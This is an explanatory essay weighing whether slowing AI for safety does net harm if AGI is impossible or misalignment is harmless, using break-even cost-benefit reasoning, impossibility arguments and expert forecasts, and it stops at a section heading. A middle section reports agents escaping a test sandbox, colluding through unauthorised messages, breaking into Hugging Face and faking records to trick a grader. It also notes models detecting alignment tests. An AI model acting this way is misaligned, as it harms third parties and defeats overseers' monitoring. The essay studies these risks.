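# Whether slowing AI for safety does net harm if AGI is impossible or misalignment is not a real risk

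## The argument, the possible worlds and the costs

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist today. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of that work. The main worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment in a weak system leads to bad answers and broken software, but some researchers fear that in a superintelligence it could lead to human extinction.

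Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed many safeguards, and some of these make AI systems arrive later than they otherwise would. Any safety rule, test, agreement or pause with that effect is a slowing measure. The objection to slowing measures, in its plainest form, runs as follows:

1. A slowing measure costs something whatever the truth about AI turns out to be.
2. It prevents a catastrophe only if AGI is possible and misalignment is dangerous.
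3. If AGI is impossible, or misalignment is harmless, the measure therefore does net harm.

Benefits that people never receive count as losses in this accounting, even if no one took anything from them. For example, a patient who dies in the year before a delayed cure comes out has lost the chance to be cured.

The argument is close to a truism if it only describes what happens when the danger is absent, because guarding against a nonexistent danger sacrifices something and gives no protection in return. That is far from showing that slowing AI is a mistake. Decision-makers don't know whether the danger is real, so they need to know how likely it must be to justify slowing AI. Safety measures also have good and bad effects unrelated to superintelligence, which the argument leaves out.

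### Kinds of measure and kinds of cost

Slowing covers more than pauses. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, includes a general fall in AI funding, a shift of effort from riskier projects to other work, and a halt to whole categories of work until researchers can be confident of their safety. The measures under debate fall into four groups:

- Research spending pays people to study how AI systems fail and how to control them. It slows AI only so far as the money, computers and researchers would otherwise have gone into more capable systems.
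- Testing and reporting rules oblige a developer to examine a model or to disclose what it knows about the risks. California's 2025 safety bill was a reporting rule. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, called it more modest than the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before, and noted that AI companies opposed it anyway as a first step toward heavier rules.
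- Withheld models are finished systems that a developer or a government keeps from the public, or restricts to selected users.
- Pauses stop the training of more powerful systems for a time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a worldwide halt, and an early one, because the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

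The costs are money, skilled people, delayed benefits, and power that passes to regulators or to the leading firms.

Money is the easiest cost to count, and for light rules the sums look small. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated that safety legislation might add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training runs. An American developer able to train a model ten times as big as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as big. A critic at Strange Loop Canon objected that this holds only if evaluators work separately from everyone else, which they never do, and that the need to coordinate slows the whole organisation. Alexander answered that testing itself might add a thousandth to the total, and that people at AI labs had told him most of the cost would come from complexity and personnel. He thereby partly conceded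 the objection. Skilled people are scarce, so a month an engineer spends on compliance has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the product work they could have done instead.

Delayed benefits are harder to measure and may be far larger. They include protection against other dangers. For example, if AI would speed up vaccine design, a delay leaves people exposed to the next pandemic for longer.

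The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that "nonproliferation" would concentrate power by leaving the market to a few firms. They use the term for licences, export controls and bans on models that anyone can download. A flaw in one widely used model would then expose every product built on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and only researchers inside those firms would have the access that safety research needs.

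Some restrictions are heavier than others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan judge a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They rank voluntary pre-release checks low on that scale. Permanently preventing access to powerful models would rank much higher, because governments would need continuing authority over what firms may release.

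These differences matter for the original argument because a good case against pauses can succeed without weakening the case for safety research. A research grant uses money and people's time but restricts nobody. A pause may cost the treasury very little, but it delays a great deal and needs strong enforcement.

### Three possible worlds

The argument treats "no danger" as one situation, but it is two.

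| World | What is true | What slowing loses | What slowing can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-impossible world | No one can build AGI | Gains from lesser AI during the delay | Side benefits only |
| Safe-AGI world | People can build AGI, and misalignment poses no serious danger | Gains from lesser AI, and also from AGI and superintelligence, during the delay | Side benefits only |
| Dangerous-AGI world | People can build AGI, and misalignment could cause a catastrophe | The same gains, if no catastrophe happens | A lower chance of catastrophe, plus side benefits |

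If AGI is impossible, slowing AI delays benefits such as better translation, coding tools and drug screening. Those benefits may be large, but they are limited. The loss also depends on which systems a measure covers. If AI progress will stall short of AGI, a halt on only the largest training runs may delay systems that would have performed worse than their developers expected, while a rule covering every hospital's diagnostic software delays tools that work.

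The same halt does far more harm in the safe-AGI world, and the most of any world considered. It delays the largest gains anyone has claimed for the technology, such as a superintelligence that cures most diseases, even though there is no misalignment risk to reduce.

A critic therefore cannot consistently assume that AGI is impossible and also count superintelligent medicine among the losses from slowing AI. The critic can instead give each possible world a probability and weight its losses accordingly. Likewise, if people who favour slowing expect AI powerful enough to end humanity, they cannot assume that a delay would only hold back better chatbots.

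### The break-even probability

Security analysts have long faced the same problem of rare disasters whose probability nobody can agree on. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) calculated how likely an attack must be for a security measure to justify its cost. They defined the measure's net benefit as the probability of an attack, times the loss, times the share of the risk that the measure removes, minus the cost, then set this to zero and solved for the probability. Light barriers that block the way to the cockpit whenever its door opens would cost $13.5 million a year across all US aircraft, and would pay for themselves if the chance of an otherwise successful attack exceeds 0.5 percent a year. Air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year, and pay for themselves only if there are more than two such attacks every year.

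The method carries over to AI with one change in what the terms mean. Let p be the probability that the dangerous-AGI world is the real one. Let r be the cut in the chance of catastrophe that a measure achieves in that world, L the loss if catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the measure. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so the expected benefit is p × r × L. The measure is worth having when this exceeds C. Setting the two equal gives the break-even probability:

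p* = C / (r × L)

The cut r is in percentage points, so a measure that lowers the chance of catastrophe in the dangerous world from 10 to 9 percent has an r of 0.01. The probability that the danger is real, p, is higher than the overall probability of catastrophe. For example, someone who thinks the dangerous world has a 20 percent chance of being the actual one, and that catastrophe has a 10 percent chance in that world, puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 2 percent.

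Estimating the break-even probability requires a dollar value for L. US regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The economist Charles Jones uses the same figure in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 per person. With 340 million Americans at $10 million each, L is $3.4 quadrillion, more than a century of the country's output. If r is one percentage point, r × L is $34 trillion. A measure that costs $100 billion then breaks even at a probability of about 0.3 percent, and one that costs $3 trillion, roughly a tenth of a year's output, breaks even at about 9 percent.

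| Cost of the measure | r = 0.1 percentage points | r = 1 percentage point | r = 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| $3 trillion | 88% | 9% | 0.9% |

The price put on a life makes a modest difference. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million, which lowers the two middle figures to about 0.2 and 6 percent. That price is meant for tiny risks, so applying it to the death of a whole nation is questionable, though leaving out foreigners and future generations understates the loss. The effectiveness of the measure matters much more. If the $3 trillion measure cuts the danger by only a tenth of a percentage point, only someone nearly certain that the danger is real should want it.

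Some expected-value calculations strongly favour precaution. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on the very low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist who doubts the danger. But they assume that the payment guarantees a good outcome. No actual measure does, and a programme that removed a small part of the risk would justify a much smaller payment.

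C should include delayed benefits, with each life valued at the same $10 million. A delay that denies 300,000 people a life-saving treatment they would otherwise have had therefore costs $3 trillion, even if the government spends nothing. C is also an average across the possible worlds, because the cost of a delay differs between them. Suppose a pause would cost $100 billion if AGI is impossible and $3 trillion if it is possible. A person who thinks the two equally likely should use $1.55 trillion for C, which gives a break-even probability of about 4.6 percent when r is one point.

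Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of reasoning. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They add that forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. An article in Lawfare disputes both the claim that such risks are wholly unquantifiable and the inference that governments should not regulate under uncertainty. The break-even method avoids some of the problem because it requires only a judgment about whether the danger is more or less likely than a stated threshold. People who disagree widely about the odds may still agree on whether they exceed 0.3 percent, but may not agree on whether they exceed 9 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a policy's consequences are uncertain in direction as well as size,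 and the break-even method does not remove that uncertainty.

### Benefits that arrive without any danger

Premise 2 of the argument counted only the prevention of catastrophe. Let B be the value of everything else a measure does, in whichever world turns out to be real. The formula becomes:

p* = (C − B) / (r × L)

If the $100 billion measure also saves $60 billion by reducing software failures and fraud, its break-even probability falls from about 0.3 to 0.12 percent. If these benefits (B) are at least as large as the cost (C), the measure is worth having even if the chance of catastrophe is zero, and the argument fails against it.

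Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the superintelligence story, list "no regret" policies that they expect to help however AI develops. These include research on AI risks, early warning systems, incident reporting requirements and whistleblower protection. They see nonproliferation differently, because it might help contain a superintelligence but make ordinary AI more dangerous by concentrating the market. For such a measure, B is negative and the threshold rises. If market concentration caused $50 billion of extra harm, the $100 billion measure would need a probability of about 0.44 percent.

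### Unnecessary and mistaken

A false alarm is a warning that led to protective action against a danger that proved absent or very small. The decision to act can be right even if the action proves unnecessary, but the phrase "net harm" in the argument makes it easy to treat every false alarm as an error.

Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that the cockpit barriers could stop is 1 percent, twice the break-even figure. Airlines should install them. In 99 years out of 100 no such attack will come, and anyone reviewing one of those years alone could wrongly conclude that the barriers were a waste of money. It would also be a mistake to judge the air marshal programme worthwhile because a marshal stopped a hijacking. If hijackings came once in ten years, that marshal would have saved many lives, but the programme would still fail Stewart and Mueller's test.

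To show that a decision was mistaken when made, a critic has to establish that the danger looked less likely than p* on the evidence then available, or that a cheaper measure would have worked as well. Mueller and Stewart (2014) give a good example of such an argument in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, annual spending on domestic counterterrorism in the United States rose by about $75 billion. Assuming the extra money halved the risk, they calculated that its benefits would exceed its cost only if the country would otherwise have suffered about three attacks the size of September 11 every four years. They then examined 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks since 2001, found that most of the plotters had little ability to do large-scale damage, and concluded that the increase was probably too large. The absence of a second September 11 could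 not have shown this, because it is equally consistent with the money having been wasted or having worked.

A test or pause that made sense when people knew little may stop making sense as they learn more. Keeping it in place is a new decision with its own break-even probability.

### When safety work raises the danger

So far the worst that could be true of a measure's effect on catastrophe is that it has none. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, which *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025, argue for something stranger. The three philosophers assume that AI does threaten humanity's existence, and contend that safety work can make the threat worse. Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling, so anyone who hands it over exchanges a few broken bones for a probable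 death. The version for AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for 10,000 or more deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows from this argument that people should not provide AI safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterile surgical instruments or door locks, because they do not make scalpels or burglars more dangerous over time.

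One objection is that safety might improve fast enough to prevent the failure altogether. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety gets ever harder to reach while destruction needs no precision, and that even if safety and danger stay level on average, one lapse is enough to cause the failure. These are good reasons for pessimism, but they do not make failure certain, and the first premise needs certainty or something near it. If safety work has a fair chance of preventing failure, comparing how bad two failures would be does not settle what to do.

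The third premise is plausible for techniques that make a model reliable enough to sell, since the sales pay for a stronger model. It applies poorly to pauses, because a pause keeps AI from becoming more powerful, and an online reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected that they had overlooked pauses. Pauses can backfire in another way. In the mathematical model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), if computing power does not grow, a pause in which nobody learns anything merely prolongs exposure to existing systems.

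In these cases, r in the formula is negative. The measure's expected harm then grows as the danger becomes more likely, which is the opposite of what happens in the argument from no danger. The example of the doomed climber therefore doesn't help someone who thinks AGI is impossible. The conclusion of *AI Safety* lists the impossibility of very powerful AI among the objections that others might develop against the paper's argument.

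## Could AGI be impossible, or misalignment harmless?

The belief that nobody can build AGI and the belief that AGI would be safe rest on different evidence, and someone can hold either without the other. LeCun, for example, expects machines to surpass people one day but dismisses the fear that they will take over.

### Minds that mathematics cannot model

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make the most detailed case for impossibility. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their argument has four steps:

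1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, depends on its context and never settles into a fixed range of states.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only in part. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare the result to a weather forecast, which captures some of the weather.
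4. No computer can therefore do everything that human intelligence does.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across a large group of players grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a single player who wins and loses equally often gets poorer by about 5 percent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95, so the group's average is a bad forecast for almost every player.

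Machine learning has a related weakness. Developers fit a model to past examples, and the theoretical guarantee that it will work well on new ones assumes that both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings constantly produce situations outside that distribution, so the guarantee never applies.

But the lack of a guarantee does not make failure certain. A driver who learned in one city usually copes in another without any mathematical guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith's claim of impossibility needs a further premise, that a machine can handle open-ended novelty only if someone has an adequate model of the whole system that lets people handle it. They give little reason to believe this. They also hold that the mind is physical and that the brain responds well to situations it has never met, so by their own account at least one physical system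 does what they think computers cannot.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, answer two theoretical objections. The first relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. They reply, correctly, that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function at all. The second objection is that if the brain is a physical system, and a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system, then a computer can in principle simulate a brain. They reply that the claim about quantum computers is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of a brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles. They add that an exact simulation would only reproduce one brain's course through time and still could not forecast an open environment.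 This last reply is weak, because people can't forecast open environments either, and an exact simulation of a person would presumably cope with them as well as the person does.

Landgrebe and Smith also say they do not consider a complex system's behaviour uncomputable once its equations and starting conditions are known. By "impossible" they therefore mean that nobody will ever obtain the right models, which is a confident prediction about future discoveries. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), Smith said overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus.

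An earlier prediction by Landgrebe and Smith has aged badly. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that AGI requires mastery of human dialogue and that machines could never achieve this in full generality. In practice, this meant a machine that could discuss an open-ended variety of topics without the human making special efforts. Chatbots now come close to this. The words "full generality" make it possible to deny that the requirement has been met, but they also make it hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

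### A proof about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that it can be useful to think of human cognition as computation, but say they have proved that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable when the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could finish.

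Their theorem concerns an idealised engineer who can sample pairs of situations and human responses. The engineer must find a program, within a set length, that gives human-like responses noticeably more often than random guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a fast method for this task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem computer scientists already regard as intractable. That problem is to decide whether a short program can predict every yes-or-no label in a set of data, or whether no short program can do appreciably better than a coin toss.

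Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The proof covers learners that must cope with any data a computer can generate efficiently, including encrypted data. Human behaviour is far more orderly. A person's chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. A problem can be intractable in general even when many cases are easy, and the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

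Guerzhoy also shows that the proof's mathematics stays the same if "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The proof would then imply that this task is intractable too, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. They succeeded because their design suited the structure of natural images, so a successful proof about AGI would have to show that no design could suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is possible.

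Van Rooij and Guest followed up in 2026 with an article on the use of AI in psychology. In Radboud University's *Research based on artificial intelligence models will never be an adequate substitute*, they warn psychologists against using AI systems in place of human thinking. That advice could be sound even if the theorem is wrong.

### AGI as a myth

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an illusion that distorts digital governance in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025). He says the fear of AGI rests on three mistakes: believing that a machine's intelligence can be fully general, crediting machines with desires and a wish to survive, and assuming that a superior calculator would gain unlimited power over physical resources and institutions. He would rather have governments regulate particular uses of AI.

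This is a criticism of a concept, so it proves nothing about what engineers can build. If "general intelligence" has no clear meaning, nobody can show that it is impossible. Mueller's point about power is more useful, because it applies even to a machine that everyone agrees is intelligent. It belongs with the arguments that misalignment is harmless.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

Landgrebe and Smith spend much of their 2026 paper on benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models. They report that OpenAI stopped using one popular coding test, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the answers from memory. Memorised answers inflated models' scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct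 solutions, which lowered them. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis, since a flawed test cannot show that a model lacks an ability.

They also predict that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material. Recent mathematics is a hard test of this prediction, because nobody can train a model on a proof that nobody has found. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about four-dimensional shapes (GeekRadar, December 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*). A computer check confirmed the main result. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians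 had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is a closed world with fixed rules. Choosing experiments is more open-ended. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on eight AI research tasks. Claude designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

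AI models have done less well at ordinary office work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Measured against that employee standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

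Epoch's results show that these models are not yet AGI, but are weaker evidence of a permanent barrier. None of the impossibility arguments predicts where between 82 and 100 percent progress should stop, and such a prediction would make them more convincing.

### Danger without AGI

AI could be dangerous even if the arguments that AGI is impossible are right. Landgrebe and Smith say that machines will never have a will or consciousness, but a program needs neither to break into a computer network. A system might also fall short of their definition of AGI because it could never hold a fully human conversation, yet still design a pathogen or defraud thousands of people at once.

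The benefits don't depend on the definition either. Landgrebe and Smith say that language models are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output.

Premise 2 of the original argument, that slowing AI prevents a catastrophe only if AGI is possible, is therefore too strong. Slowing AI could prevent a catastrophe if people can build AI capable enough to cause one, and a proof that machines can never match people at everything would not rule that out.

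Even a person who accepts the premise has to be very sure that AGI is impossible before that settles the question. Suppose someone would put the chance of the dangerous world at 5 percent if AGI were certainly possible. With r at one percentage point, a $100 billion measure breaks even when that chance is 0.3 percent. To bring their estimate below 0.3 percent, the person must be about 94 percent sure that AGI is impossible.

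### Three claims about harmlessness

People who say that misalignment is not a real risk may mean that it never occurs, that it occurs but people can correct it, or that it occurs but cannot cause a catastrophe. Each claim needs different evidence, but people often treat a good argument for one as an argument for all three.

Hardly any researchers believe that misalignment never occurs. Developers have known for years about reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way they did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that, in a boat-racing game, learned to circle the course collecting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

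Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2023), in *AI Is Easy to Control*, argue that people can correct misalignment. Parents and societies pass on values with crude tools such as praise and punishment, without seeing inside a child's brain, whereas AI developers can inspect every number in a model. Training adjusts all of these numbers directly toward the behaviour that earns reward, and developers can rerun a model in thousands of invented situations. Belrose and Pope add that human values fill the training data, so models learn them early, and that each controllable generation of AI can help control the next. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent.

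In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable system has only the power people give it, and that organisations hand over important decisions slowly. They think a machine that follows instructions too literally would fail at small jobs, where people could correct it, long before anyone put it in charge of large ones. They expect ordinary precautions such as monitoring, limited access and emergency stops to catch most of the remaining problems.

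In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun trace the human desire for dominance to evolution, which rewarded ancestors who competed for food, mates and status. They argue that AI systems did not evolve this way, so intelligence alone gives them no reason to seek control. LeCun has also proposed building machines around objectives and guardrails that they could not alter.

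### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 was a serious test of these arguments. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the attack on Hugging Face soon afterwards as an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the central week. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work alone, had exchanged about 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the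 answers. They attacked Hugging Face to get information about the automatic grader, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. According to OpenAI, the version of the grader in use did not check for unearned answers, so the effort raised no scores.

The most determined misbehaviour came from agents with large computing budgets and tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some agents wrote in their working notes that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued anyway.

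The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. It then locked away the model most responsible, delayed training runs and tightened its monitoring. The agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customer data or services.

The incident counts against part of each argument for harmlessness. Belrose and Pope are right that developers control the training process, but OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that helped produce the model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. Developers can adjust every number in a model and still reward the wrong behaviour if cheating can pass their tests.

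The agents also sought passwords and control of other people's computers, without any evolved desire for dominance, because these were useful for passing a test. A machine can therefore seek power as a means to a mundane objective, even if LeCun is right that intelligence creates no wish to rule. The agents also took access that nobody had given them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people give AI its power needs amending.

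Their confidence in ordinary precautions is better supported. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited nuclear systems, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, whereas nuclear plants often cut critical systems off from the internet. If stricter isolation and faster monitoring would have stopped the attack, routine security was partly to blame. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody can patch every route a creative AI might find.

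In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating on record six months earlier to a full AI takeover. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators read contained records of actions that the agents had faked to deceive the grader, and these could also mislead a human reader. Cotra expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. They could then interfere with security systems and recruit newer models, until the company depended on systems it no longer controlled.

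Cotra presents "halfway" as a personal impression, and there is no scale to check it against. Many steps lie between a hidden program and control of a government. But her account points to the weakest part of the belief that misalignment stays correctable, which is that people can only correct what they detect. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, yet OpenAI took about a week to notice them.

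### Later models

Tests since July give some support to the view that developers can fix these problems. In a test environment that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. OpenAI also acted on bad results by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that fell short in alignment tests.

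A twelvefold improvement is impressive, but the models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about benchmarks applies here too, because a score is less informative once the system has learned to recognise the test.

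As of the end of 2026, misalignment has occurred in AI systems. It has so far been correctable, though with a worrying delay in July. No misaligned AI has caused a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence that none could, because most systems have lacked both the ability and the access to cause one.

### What experts think the odds are

Expert forecasts for AGI have moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65 percent, according to Digg (November 2026). Landgrebe and Smith, however, put the chance of ever reaching AGI at zero.

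Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are older and vary more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, about extinction from AI by 2100. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave the BBC an estimate for the next thirty years.

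These figures are overall chances of catastrophe, so the quantity to compare with them is p × r, the amount by which a measure cuts the overall chance. To break even at the same $3.4 quadrillion loss, a $100 billion measure must cut that chance by about 0.003 percentage points, and a $3 trillion measure by about 0.09 percentage points. The table shows each cut as a share of each person's or group's estimate of the risk.

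| Source of the estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk a $100 billion measure must remove | Share a $3 trillion measure must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | At least 29% | More than all of it |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.38% | 0.8% | 23% |
| Belrose and Pope | About 1% | 0.3% | 9% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament (median) | 3% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Surveyed AI researchers (median) | 5% | 0.06% | 2% |
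| Hinton | 10–20% | 0.01–0.03% | 0.4–0.9% |

The estimates cover different events and periods, so small differences between rows mean little, but large ones matter for expensive measures. To justify its cost, a $3 trillion pause would need to remove about a fiftieth of the danger on the median surveyed researcher's estimate, but nearly a quarter on the median superforecaster's. A $100 billion measure would need to remove only a small share of the danger, even on Belrose and Pope's optimistic estimate. Only someone close to LeCun's view has a strong reason to reject it on the odds alone, and such a person may see the whole calculation as a Pascal's wager.

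The catastrophe estimates all predate the Hugging Face attack, and some future observations should change them further. If models began to meet Epoch's employee standard on unfamiliar work, the case for a permanent barrier would lose most of its remaining support. Several years without progress, despite far more computing power, would strengthen that case. The most reassuring result on misalignment would be a continued fall in misbehaviour among models that could not tell a test from real use. Discovering incidents sooner after they happen would also be reassuring.

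Some of this evidence may never become public. Booth reported that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the July attack, because California and New York require companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The six months in Cotra's forecast end around February 2027. Finding a hidden AI presence inside a company would largely vindicate her forecast, but if no one reports one, outsiders will not know whether one existed.

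## Money and people spent on safety research

Because safety research restricts nobody, its cost is almost entirely opportunity cost.

The field's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety work, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, an online digest of grantmakers, covers Coefficient Giving and ten other funders. Its estimates for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The total also excludes governments and the AI companies' own safety teams.

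Spending on AI is far larger than spending on AI safety. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX would make up to $828 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it in data centres and chips. At that rate, the five companies would spend $1.8 billion, about the total for safety philanthropy, every 19 hours. Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecast worldwide AI spending of $2.59 trillion for the year. Safety philanthropy equals about 0.07% of that amount.

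The workforce is small too. In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy and related work. The true number of people doing safety work is higher, because many academics and company researchers do similar work under another name. The workforce is also growing fast, and between 2,000 and 2,500 people should complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. The grants pay many safety workers' salaries, which already reflect much of the opportunity cost of their time.

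Sums this small take too few resources from AI development to slow it much, but they could slow it by funding advocacy. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits, off-switches and certification of data centres among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who finances one of the larger funds. If such advocacy succeeds, the resulting law could cost thousands of times more than the grant, and a critic should attribute that cost to the law rather than to the research spending.

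### What the money would buy in global health

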